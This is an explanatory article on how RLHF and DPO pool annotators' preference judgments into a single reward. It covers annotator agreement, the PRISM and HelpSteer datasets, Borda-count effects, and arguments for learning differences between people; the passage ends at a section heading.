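# Do human values vary across individuals and groups when they are learned from preferences?

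## How values are learned from preferences, and the ways they can vary

Developers of AI chatbots train their systems partly on human judgments. People called annotators pick the better of two answers to the same question, or score a single answer on a scale. Developers then adjust the language model (the system that writes the text) to produce more answers like the ones annotators favored. Researchers call the aim of this work alignment, which means getting an AI system to act in line with what people want or value.

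Annotators often disagree. For example, one may think an answer about religion is fair while another finds it insulting. Some disagreements come from differences in what people consider important. Others arise because an annotator selects the wrong answer by accident or makes up an opinion on the spot, or because two annotators imagine different situations or understand a word such as "freedom" differently. The source of a disagreement matters to developers because they can address errors by collecting better data, but must decide whom the model should follow when people's values really differ.

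### From a comparison to a trained model

The modern form of the method comes from work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tried to teach a system tasks that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula, such as a robot's backflip. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the clip that came closer to the task. Each choice took three to five seconds on average, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach the backflip. The system used these choices to estimate a reward, a number for each stretch of behaviour, which Christiano and colleagues treat as a hidden factor that explains the judgments.

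Developers of language models applied the idea to text and called it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps. Developers first train a general language model on good examples of the task. The model then writes pairs of answers to each prompt (the question or instruction it receives), and annotators mark the answer they prefer. Next, developers fit a second model, called a reward model, to these choices, so that it gives each answer to a prompt a single score. Finally, they train the language model by trial and error to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting far from the model it started as. The penalty keeps its answers close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

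Fitting the reward model requires some assumption about how scores turn into choices. A popular one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. If $r(A)$ is 2 and $r(B)$ is 1, the probability that an annotator picks A is 0.73. A difference of 2 would give 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, because the probability depends only on the difference. A reward model fitted this way therefore does not show whether either answer is good in itself.

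Developers fit the scores by penalising the reward model for each recorded choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if an annotator picks A and 1.31 if an annotator picks B, and a choice of B pulls the two scores closer together. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle at the values that make the recorded choices most probable.

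The formula has a single $r$ for everyone and no term for who made the choice. Suppose 100 annotators compare A and B, and 73 pick A. All 100 might lean mildly towards A, each picking B about a quarter of the time, or 73 might firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B. The fitted gap between the scores is about 1 in both cases. Whether such pooling cancels out mistakes or erases a minority is disputed. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, but their model does not allow for an annotator who consistently wants something else.

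Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes the separate reward model. They showed that the score of an answer can be read off the language model itself:

$$r(A) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

Here $\pi(A)$ is the probability of answer A under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)$ is its probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalized for drifting from that starting point. The prompt term cancels because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Developers can then train the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of each preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one. This is simpler to run, but all annotators still share one $r$, which is now represented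 implicitly by the language model.

That one $r$ has often been learned from few people's feedback. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers and found that most of those that trained language models on feedback relied on fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate the model. In one 2022 project, 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback.

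### Values, preferences and recorded ratings

A value is something a person treats as important across many choices, such as freedom or loyalty. A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as answer A over answer B, and may or may not express a value. A rating is only a record of an annotator's click or final slider position.

The machine-learning literature has not distinguished preferences from values. In the papers that Kirk and colleagues reviewed, "preference" could mean usefulness, stylistic taste or a principle of behaviour, and "value" could mean acceptable social conduct or a habit of making decisions unlikely to cause harm. They note that in ordinary speech, values are stronger than preferences and serve as guiding principles or life goals.

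Inferring a value from a rating takes two steps, from the rating to a preference and from the preference to a value, and either can fail. On the first step, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that standard practice assumes the annotator has a preference about the answers and that the task captures it. Both assumptions are reasonable when one answer is plainly better, but much less so when the question is abstract, unfamiliar or moral. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, also treat feedback as a measurement, one that depends on the annotator's knowledge and tiredness and on what the interface lets them express. They add that a true reward function might not exist where people judge by subjective and possibly inconsistent standards.

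Inferring a person's values from their preferences can go wrong even when the preferences are sincere. Someone who firmly believes in free speech may prefer an answer that argues for censorship because the alternative rambles or gets a fact wrong. A single comparison cannot show whether they chose the answer for its quality or its position, but many comparisons could if quality and position varied independently.

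Some researchers have hoped to do much more than predict which answer people will pick. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes inferring an explicit utility function from human behaviour. This is a formula that scores outcomes by how much people care about them, and an AI system could then pursue it more capably than people do themselves. The inference needs a theory of human mistakes, because otherwise a person's failure to achieve their goals looks like evidence that they have different goals. Commenters on the essay doubted that even one person's values are settled enough to infer, because someone who hears one convincing moral argument, and never hears a rival one, may end up with different aims in life. If they are right, values vary to some extent even within a single person.

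### Five parts of a rating

Suppose that a user asks a chatbot whether a social network should delete posts that mock a religion, and that the chatbot argues for leaving them up unless they threaten someone. Two annotators, Ines and Daniel, score this answer from 1 to 100. Ines gives it 80 and Daniel gives it 40. Their ratings can be written as a sum:

rating = shared part + group part + personal part + part that depends on person and context together + error

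The figures below are invented, to show how the sum might come out.

| Part | Meaning | Ines | Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | The average rating this answer would get from everyone | 60 | 60 |
| Group | How far the annotator's group departs from that average | +5 | −5 |
| Personal | How far the annotator departs from the group, on one question after another | +8 | −7 |
| Person and context | How far the annotator departs further on this topic or in this situation | +4 | −10 |
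| Error | What would change if the annotator rated the same answer again | +3 | +2 |
| Recorded rating | | 80 | 40 |

The shared 60 might come from clear writing and correct facts, which nearly everybody likes. People in Ines's country are somewhat more tolerant of offensive speech than people in Daniel's, and Ines is more tolerant than most people in her country, whether the subject is satire, protest or a novel. Daniel accepts crude political satire but not mockery of religion, and he gave his ratings in a week when vandals had damaged his place of worship. The remaining variation comes from imprecision in positioning the slider.

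Of the 40 points between Daniel and Ines, 10 come from the group part, 15 from the personal part, 14 from person and context together, and 1 from error. It makes sense to look for a difference in values in the group and personal parts, because they recur across many choices, but they don't prove that one exists. Daniel may value freedom as much as Ines does but take it to include freedom from insult. His reaction to this topic may also express a value, reverence for the sacred, that most questions in the set don't involve.

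Researchers cannot recover any of this from the numbers 80 and 40 alone. To estimate the shared part, they need many annotators to score the same answers. For the group part, they need many annotators from each group, so they can compare the gap between group averages with the spread within each group. With only one annotator per country, they cannot separate Ines's personal effect from her country's. For the personal part, each annotator must judge many questions that raise the same issue in different settings. To isolate the joint effect of person and context, the same annotator must judge the same answer more than once in each of several contexts, such as with a new wording of the question or a different target of the mockery. To estimate error, researchers need annotators to score an identical answer again in a later session.

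Psychologists who study taste have used similar breakdowns for years. In *Warm, lively, rough?*, a study of how people respond to artworks, participants rated each work twice, so the researchers could measure how consistent each person's ratings were as well as how much people agreed with one another. Without the second rating, they could not have distinguished lasting personal taste from passing fluctuation.

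People also use rating scales differently. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations* gives the example of two people who rate the same three images 1, 2, 3 and 5, 6, 7. They agree on the order and spacing, but the second person may like all three images more or may just favour the upper end of the scale. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* treats such overall differences as ambiguous and counts only a rater's departures from others on particular items as personal taste. Comparisons avoid the problem, since a habit of adding four points to everything cancels out when the same person judges both A and B. However, a single choice of A over B does not record how strongly the person prefers A.

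*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) applied a similar breakdown to an AI benchmark in which three annotators rated the emojis that language models had chosen for various sentences. Setting aside differences between the language models, 29.1% of the variance in ratings came from some annotators rating higher overall than others, 22.9% from individual annotators' reactions to particular items, and 7.3% from the items themselves, while 32.6% was residual noise. One model's rank ranged from first to last depending on which annotator was left out. Three annotators are far too few to show how much people in general differ about emojis, let alone about values, but the case shows how much an average can depend on who is on the panel.

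Few studies report repeated answers from the same annotator. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count by Abercrombie and colleagues, who searched more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research and found 56 that reported whether annotators gave the same answer at different times. Repeated answers also can't show whether annotators understood a question the same way. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" and one who always reads it as "emotionally supportive" will both be highly consistent. Their stable disagreement would be counted in the personal part of the sum, even though they were answering different questions. To detect this, researchers need to ask several questions about the same idea or ask annotators what they took the word to mean.

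### The PRISM dataset

Much of the evidence on how people differ in their judgments of AI comes from one dataset, PRISM. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. The researchers drew samples in Britain and the United States to match the census on age, sex and ethnicity, and set quotas elsewhere so that no region would dominate.

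Participants first filled in a survey about their stated preferences, meaning what people say matters to them. They described their values in their own words, wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave, and used sliders to rate the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy, creativity and safety. Nearly everyone wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. Opinions varied widely on the importance of alignment with values, which had an average score of 54.

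The same people then held conversations with language models. Each participant was meant to hold six: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something people in their community would disagree on. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model. At the end, participants rated how well that model had done on the qualities from the survey and how much each quality had mattered to their choice. The resulting dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 68,371 scored answers, each linked to a profile of the person who gave the score. Researchers can therefore compare what people say they want with what they rate highly, as *Abstract Priorities,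 Concrete Rewards* (2026) does.

PRISM is less suited to separating the influences on a rating. Participants chose their own topics, so two people seldom scored the same text, and no one was asked to score an answer twice. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a person's general outlook from the effect of the topic they chose. Kirk and colleagues did find groups of participants who had asked the same question. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants had all asked whether God exists. Ratings still differed within these groups, which suggests that choice of topic does not explain all of the disagreement, but the groups are too small to establish how much it leaves unexplained.

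The sample also has limits. All participants were crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. About 99% of the text is in English. Some regional labels are broader than the groups they describe, and 94% of the participants in the Middle East group are from Israel. Kirk and colleagues also could not rule out that some participants rated bad answers highly because they found an offensive model more entertaining. The models date from late 2023, and their developers had already tuned them towards particular norms, so participants could express preferences only among the behaviours those models still displayed.

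## The view that people share one target and disagreement is mostly error

Giving each answer one score makes sense if all annotators are trying to judge the same thing and some of them get it wrong. Two annotators who choose differently are then like two nurses who get different readings of the same patient's pulse. There is one right number, and counting again helps them get closer to it. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) points out that both RLHF and DPO often assume that annotators share the same preferences.

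### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose that one of two answers really is better and that each annotator picks it 70% of the time. If three annotators vote, the majority is right 78% of the time, and with eleven it is right 92% of the time. Voting helps because mistakes vary from person to person, while correct judgments agree. Averaging ratings helps for the same reason, and using four times as many annotators halves the typical random error. A pooled reward model (one trained on everyone's judgments without regard to who gave them) gets some of this benefit even if only one person judged each pair, because it fits thousands of similar pairs at once and one careless click has little influence.

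The calculation only works if the mistakes are independent. If all annotators slightly overrate long answers, adding annotators makes the wrong result more certain. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research which found that human judgments collected for RLHF favor longer answers overall. This is consistent with the error view, because a bias that everyone shares is still an error about a shared target.

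Pooling judgments does seem to recover a signal that single judgments hide. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and any two of them agreed only 56.0% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Yet a language model acting as judge agreed with the majority vote 72.0% of the time. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) explains how such a gap can arise even if the model is no better a judge than people. Averaging several raters removes part of what is peculiar to each, so it is easier to agree with the average than with any one rater. But the peculiar part need not be error. If most people in a town preferred chocolate ice cream to vanilla, a good forecaster could predict that majority, but the people who preferred vanilla would not be mistaken.

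Asking the same person twice gives better evidence of error. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called one answer only slightly better, they favoured it again in 17 of 29 cases.

A short calculation shows how much disagreement this could explain. Suppose each person has a settled favourite in every pair and picks it with probability $q$, independently each time. Two choices by that person match if both are right or both are wrong, so

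$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.68$$

which gives $q = 0.8$. Now take two people who have the same favourite and the same $q$. They too would agree 68% of the time. An agreement rate in the high sixties between annotators is therefore what we would expect if they wanted exactly the same thing and were as unsteady as these ten. The sample is tiny, and people may be steadier on other tasks, but a developer who sees annotators disagree on a third of comparisons cannot conclude from that alone that they have different preferences.

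### How often annotators agree

Many requests also have clearly better answers, such as a program that runs without crashing or a date that is correct. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people's judgments of an answer's correctness agree almost perfectly with their judgments of its overall quality. In *TaP* (2025), annotators agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time on 300 pairs of answers to general instructions.

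Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The figures below use a version that counts large disagreements, such as "much better" against "much worse", far more heavily than small ones.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets show how much measured agreement depends on what happens after annotators submit their judgments. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), about 1,000 annotators scored answers for helpfulness, and their first scores had a kappa of 0.465. At least two people then reviewed each score, and kappa rose to 0.706. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) collected direct comparisons and kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did the same on a larger scale, with more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries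 and regions and over 40,000 pairs of answers.

| Judgments | Treatment | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref comparisons, in Zhang and colleagues | All judgments kept | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 scores turned into comparisons, in Zhang and colleagues | All judgments kept | 0.389 |
| *HelpSteer2* helpfulness scores | First round | 0.465 |
| *HelpSteer2* helpfulness scores | After human review | 0.706 |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Outliers and wide disagreements removed | 0.843 |
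| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Ties removed as well | 0.878 |
| Wang and colleagues | Outliers and wide disagreements removed | 0.890 |

The last figure, which looks like near-consensus among thousands of people from all over the world, was calculated after a filter had removed some of the disagreement. Suppose five annotators score a pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), and they give −2, −2, −1, +2 and +3. The developers keep the three closest scores, −2, −2 and −1, average them and record that the first answer is better. Two of the five annotators preferred the second answer, one of them strongly, but their scores don't count towards the kappa. If even the three closest scores had differed by more than two points, the developers would have dropped the pair altogether. Wang and colleagues drop such pairs because the task may have been too subjective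 or the annotators may have missed something important. Missing something important is an error, but disagreement on a subjective task might reflect a difference in what people want, and the filter drops the pair in both cases.

Clearer guidance can also raise agreement, as the error view predicts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that when people relabeled a set of human-verified comparisons, their labels matched the original ones 76% to 81% of the time. Language models that worked under human guidance and saw similar verified examples matched the original labels 84% to 93% of the time. We would expect this result whether guidance helps a judge see which answer is better or tells the judge whose standard to apply.

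The same ambiguity arises when disagreement is treated as a sign of difficulty. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items. A language model matched the human verdict more often where the humans agreed, and the paper concludes that disagreement is a valid measure of an item's difficulty. But a model would also do worse on items where people want different things, because there is no common verdict to match.

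Zhang and colleagues tried to determine whether disagreement is mostly error by examining two datasets that kept each annotator's judgments. They selected the pairs on which annotators favoured different answers, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded likely causes, often more than one per pair. Differences over length were a cause in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Vague requests, where the answers reflected different but reasonable interpretations, were a cause in 20% and 22%. Errors were a cause in only 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual leanings rather than noise.

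This is evidence against the strong form of the error view, but weaker evidence than it looks from the percentages. The scheme uses "errors" to mean mistakes in the chatbot's answers, such as a false claim that one annotator spotted and another missed. It has no category for annotators who were tired or would have chosen differently on another day, and a reader who sees only the two answers could hardly detect such cases. Almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a reader can usually find a sensible reason for a choice that was in fact close to random. Also, few people would call a preference for short answers a value.

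### Shared values and shared brains

The error view would gain support if people had much the same values, and the best-known evidence that they do is a worldwide survey reported by Schwartz and Bardi (2001) in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*. People rated 56 or 57 values, each with a short explanation, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The researchers grouped the values into ten types and averaged the ratings for each type. They used representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries, and checked the results against samples of roughly 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 countries and 19,000 students in 54.

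The average ranking of values was similar across samples. In the 13 main samples, benevolence (care for the people close to you) came first. Self-direction (thinking and choosing for yourself) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) tied for second, followed in order by security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition and power. The teachers' average ratings correlated at 0.98 with those of the main samples, where 1 would mean an identical pattern. Of all the samples, 83% had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the common ranking.

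Schwartz and Bardi give two reasons to think people mean it when they rate kindness highly in a survey. Answers to the same questionnaire predict behaviour such as voting, consumer purchases and choice of occupation, and in Finland and Israel, people who tried harder to look good did not report stronger values. So people probably do tend, broadly, to put kindness above power, and an AI developer who trains a chatbot to be honest and considerate is unlikely to offend most of the world.

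However, the survey does not show that individuals agree. Two countries would have identical national averages if, in each, half of the people put self-direction first and tradition last, and the other half did the reverse. Schwartz and Bardi themselves stress that individuals and groups differ substantially around the common ranking. We also can't predict from a shared ranking what people will choose when two values conflict. Two people can both put benevolence above conformity and still disagree about whether a chatbot should help a teenager hide a relationship from their parents, because each sees a different answer as the kind one.

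*The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), by Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, gives an evolutionary reason to expect people to be deeply similar. Complicated organs depend on many genes working together. If an organ needed six genes and each were present in 10% of the population, only one person in a million would have all six, so the organ would almost never work and natural selection could not favour it. A gene that depends on another can therefore spread only once the other is nearly universal. Yudkowsky concludes that complex machinery, including the brain's, must be common to the whole species, apart from some differences between the sexes. Individuals differ only in small ways, as one bird has slightly smoother feathers than another. Yudkowsky also cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, which includes humour, marriage rituals, promises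 and sexual jealousy.

Readers objected to some of the biology. One pointed out that a gene can spread even when only 20% of people carry the gene it depends on, although selection for the dependent gene is weaker. Others mentioned traits that are useful only while they are rare, so several variants persist. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010), a later post on the same forum, draws on a book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending. They accept that humans have had too little time to evolve new complex organs, but argue that minor changes can spread quickly and have powerful effects.

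Even if Yudkowsky is right about the machinery, much more argument is needed to show that people share values. Everyone is born with much the same capacity for language, yet some people grow up speaking Korean and others Swahili, and values could work the same way. A reply to commenters under the essay, apparently from Yudkowsky, accepts that the principle does not hold for ideas and inventions, which can change in large jumps. Another commenter argued that what all humans have in common can't settle a moral dispute between them, since any position a person holds must be compatible with human nature. The reply was that the essay was not meant as groundwork for that sort of argument. The essay makes it likely that people everywhere can understand one another's fear and affection, but it gives little reason to think they would prefer the same chatbot answer about abortion.

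### What pooling computes when people differ

If annotators do want different things, a pooled reward model still produces one ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which one. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but that the reward model never receives as input, such as who the annotator was, what mood they were in or which standard they applied. They proved that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda count is its average share of wins against the other answers:

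$$\text{Borda}(a) = \text{average over every other answer } b \text{ of } P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C. Sixty percent of annotators rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and forty percent rank them B, C, A. Nobody makes mistakes, and each pair comes up equally often.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
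| A | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | | 0.2 |

The reward model ranks B first, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. The Bradley–Terry formula allows only one score per answer, and no three scores can reproduce all the win rates in the table. Fitting instead adjusts the scores until each answer's average predicted win rate against its opponents equals its actual average. With C at 0, the best fit puts A at about 1.24 and B at about 1.55. The reward model then predicts that 58% of people will prefer B to A, but only 40% do. More data would not help, because even an unlimited supply of comparisons would give these scores.

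A committee might well settle on B, because every annotator ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. But developers who train a pooled reward model may not realise that they have adopted a voting rule, and this rule has some odd properties.

One is that the winner depends on which answers were compared. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that DPO also follows the Borda count, and that its ranking can change when the mix of sampled answers changes. In the example above, if A and B appear equally often in the comparisons, A comes first when C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled answers, and B comes first when C makes up more than a fifth. The winner can therefore change with how often a language model writes C, an answer nobody puts first, even if no annotator changes their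 mind.

Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.4, C's would rise to 0.5, and A would win with 0.6. Paid annotators who judge scattered pairs of answers have little reason to try this and would find it hard to coordinate. An organised group that knew its ratings would shape a widely used chatbot might have a reason to try it and be able to coordinate.

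Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on real data. They used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both together, then tested all three models on pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into producing something dangerous. The model trained on harmlessness scored the dangerous answer higher for 3.7% of the prompts, the one trained on helpfulness for 52.4%, and the pooled one for 25.1%. On ordinary questions, the pooled model still recognised the more helpful answer with 68.2% accuracy, against 72.6% for the model trained on helpfulness alone. The annotators' choices differed because of their instructions, not their values. But the pooled model had no record of which instruction lay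 behind each choice, so it learned a blend of the two standards.

### How comparisons hide the strength of a preference

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate another problem using the example of a chatbot that advises American high school students about college. The company behind it asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This spares the majority a small annoyance, but some poorer students never find out how they could afford college.

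The comparisons don't show this imbalance. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A to answer B, the other 40% prefer B, and nobody makes mistakes. In one population, each member of the majority gains 1 point from getting A instead of B, and each member of the minority loses 10, so A leaves people 3.4 points worse off on average. In another, each member of the majority gains 10 points and each member of the minority loses 1, so A leaves people 5.6 points better off on average. Both populations produce the same data, 60% for A and 40% for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, however many it has.

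People's mistakes can help show how strong their preferences are. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person who cares a lot about a choice almost always makes it the same way, while a person who barely cares wavers. A pooled reward model cannot use this information, because it does not track which choices came from the same person. Suppose that everyone picks A 60% of the time. By the formula, everyone mildly prefers A, by about 0.4 points. Now suppose instead that 80% of people pick A 75% of the time, and the other 20% pick it 0.1% of the time. A is still picked 60% of the time overall, but the average preference is now about 0.5 points in favour of B, because the minority cares much more.

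Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that if there are at least two types of people, no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, even when people sometimes answer the same comparison differently. But if developers know that the same person made two of the recorded choices, they can estimate how widely people's preferences vary and partly correct for it. To learn the best average policy exactly with a direct method such as DPO, they need a judgment from every type of person on every pair. Even then, Shirali and colleagues show, such a method can learn only from the pairs on which all types agree, so it wastes much of the data.

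They also give an example in which pooling picks an answer that nobody feels strongly about. One third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward, but the Borda count ranks medium ones first. Many people would call that a reasonable compromise. Whether it is one depends on whether the average reward is the right target. Averaging assumes that 10 points for one person are worth the same as 10 points for another, and no set of choices can confirm that.

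### Several acceptable answers in Malaysia

Comparisons may also exaggerate disagreement, because they force people to choose between answers even when they would accept both. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, examined this in Malaysia, where ethnicity, religion, language and region all divide opinion. Their example is the country's year of independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963, so either year may be a sensible answer depending on who is asking.

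The researchers turned topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts into prompts and had three language models answer each one. Twenty participants from several ethnic groups rated the answers, with three raters per prompt. Each rater marked every answer separately as acceptable or not and gave a brief reason. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), a majority of the raters accepted at least two answers. For these prompts, a rule that kept only the most accepted answer would have discarded another with majority support. For example, when the prompt was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three raters accepted an answer that gave practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

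With three raters, a majority is only two people, so the 79% needs to be compared with a chance baseline. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, an answer would win over at least two of three raters about 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have two or more such answers, which is almost exactly the observed figure. Participants wrote a reason for each verdict, so this doesn't mean they were marking answers at random, but it does mean that the 79% cannot show that the extra answers reflect distinct cultural outlooks. The baseline also gives no support for Chua and colleagues' view that 79% is a likely lower bound because the raters assigned to a regional or ethnic issue might not have come from the group concerned.

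The instructions may also have raised the acceptance rate, since participants read that there was no single correct answer and that they could accept as many as they liked. This was a fair way to find out what people would tolerate, but it doesn't show how they would have answered without the prompting. The sample of twenty people, with only one person in some age groups, also cannot represent Malaysia, and Chua and colleagues do not claim that it does.

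More importantly, people can accept several answers without holding different sets of values. In 225 of the 321 cases in which a participant judged a prompt, the participant accepted more than one answer. If most people would be content with either of two answers, they agree with one another to that extent. A defender of pooling could even find the result reassuring, because a chatbot that gave either answer would satisfy a majority. Evidence of different values would be one group accepting only the first answer and another group only the second, with the same split recurring across many prompts. The study's main results count acceptances per answer and per person, so they cannot show this pattern.

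The study does make a good case that a forced choice doesn't show what people think of the answer they didn't choose. Most people may reject that answer, or they may like it almost as much as the winner. A reward model can in principle distinguish these cases by giving close scores to two good answers, but it may not do so very well in practice. When Zhang and colleagues trained a standard reward model on majority votes, it gave the higher-scoring answer an average 79% chance of winning where annotators clearly agreed, and 66% where most of them had called the pair a tie, although 50% would have been right for ties.

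### When pooling is adequate

Defenders of pooling can accept the Borda result and still argue that pooling does little harm in most cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues supply the best argument for this themselves. Each person's opinion of an answer can be treated as the average opinion plus a personal deviation. If the deviations for different answers are independent of one another and have the same spread and shape, then under mild conditions pooling ranks the answers by their average benefit. This holds whether the deviations come from carelessness or from sincere differences in taste, so a pooled reward model can give the right order even if the error view is false.

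That condition is plausible for much of what people ask chatbots to do. If two answers explain how to fix a bicycle and one leaves out a step, some annotators will prefer the incomplete one for its tone or layout, but there is no reason for these tastes to favour one answer systematically. The condition fails for the Pell Grant, where the deviations are concentrated on one answer and come from one group, which cares about it far more than everyone else does. Questions about religion or politics seem likely to have the same structure.

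Defenders can also argue that it is sometimes good to give strong preferences less weight, as the Borda count does compared with an average. This hurts poorer students in the college example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A small group that passionately wanted a chatbot to praise its leader would have less influence under the Borda count than under an average. Shirali and colleagues allow that one policy for everybody may be better than a tailored one where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preference. A question about the dose of a medicine is an obvious candidate.

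Developers can't find out from anonymous comparisons whether the favourable condition holds, because such data leave out the deviations. Some recent datasets supply the overlapping judgments needed to check it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes one in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts and the median annotator completed 26 conversations, against six in PRISM. With such data, a researcher can check whether the people who dissent on one prompt also dissent on the next. If the dissenters change from prompt to prompt with no pattern, pooling their judgments loses little. If the same annotators are repeatedly in the minority together, averaging has not removed an error, and the developer has to decide how to handle their disagreement.

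## The view that differences between people should be learned

A developer who finds the same annotators repeatedly in the minority could track them and try to learn what they want. Supporters of this approach hold that disagreement carries information about people, which is lost when their answers are pooled. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that the usual effort to minimise disagreement assumes a single correct answer, although people may disagree because a question is subjective or has several plausible answers. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, similarly criticises most alignment research for treating preferences as uniform when they vary between people and even within one person.

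Supporters also argue that pooling is not neutral. A pooled reward model reduces its training loss most by predicting the choices of whoever supplied most of the judgments. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *MaxMin-RLHF* by having the language model GPT-4 simulate two groups of annotators with different tastes. They trained a pooled reward model on various mixtures of the groups' choices and measured how often it predicted each group's choices correctly. The last column below weights the two accuracies by each group's share of the training data.

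| Majority to minority in training | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Accuracy on data with the same mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Once one group is twice as large as the other, the reward model predicts the minority's choices worse than chance. The last column suggests that a developer could easily miss this. With a 10 to 1 mix, an ordinary test on data from the same source would show 68.9% accuracy, slightly more than with balanced data. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that the gap between the pooled reward and a group's own reward has a lower limit. This limit rises as the group's share of the data falls and as its preferences become more distinctive. The researchers created the groups themselves, so the experiment shows how pooling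 affects a minority but not whether human annotators divide into such groups.

### Why one anonymous answer per person is not enough

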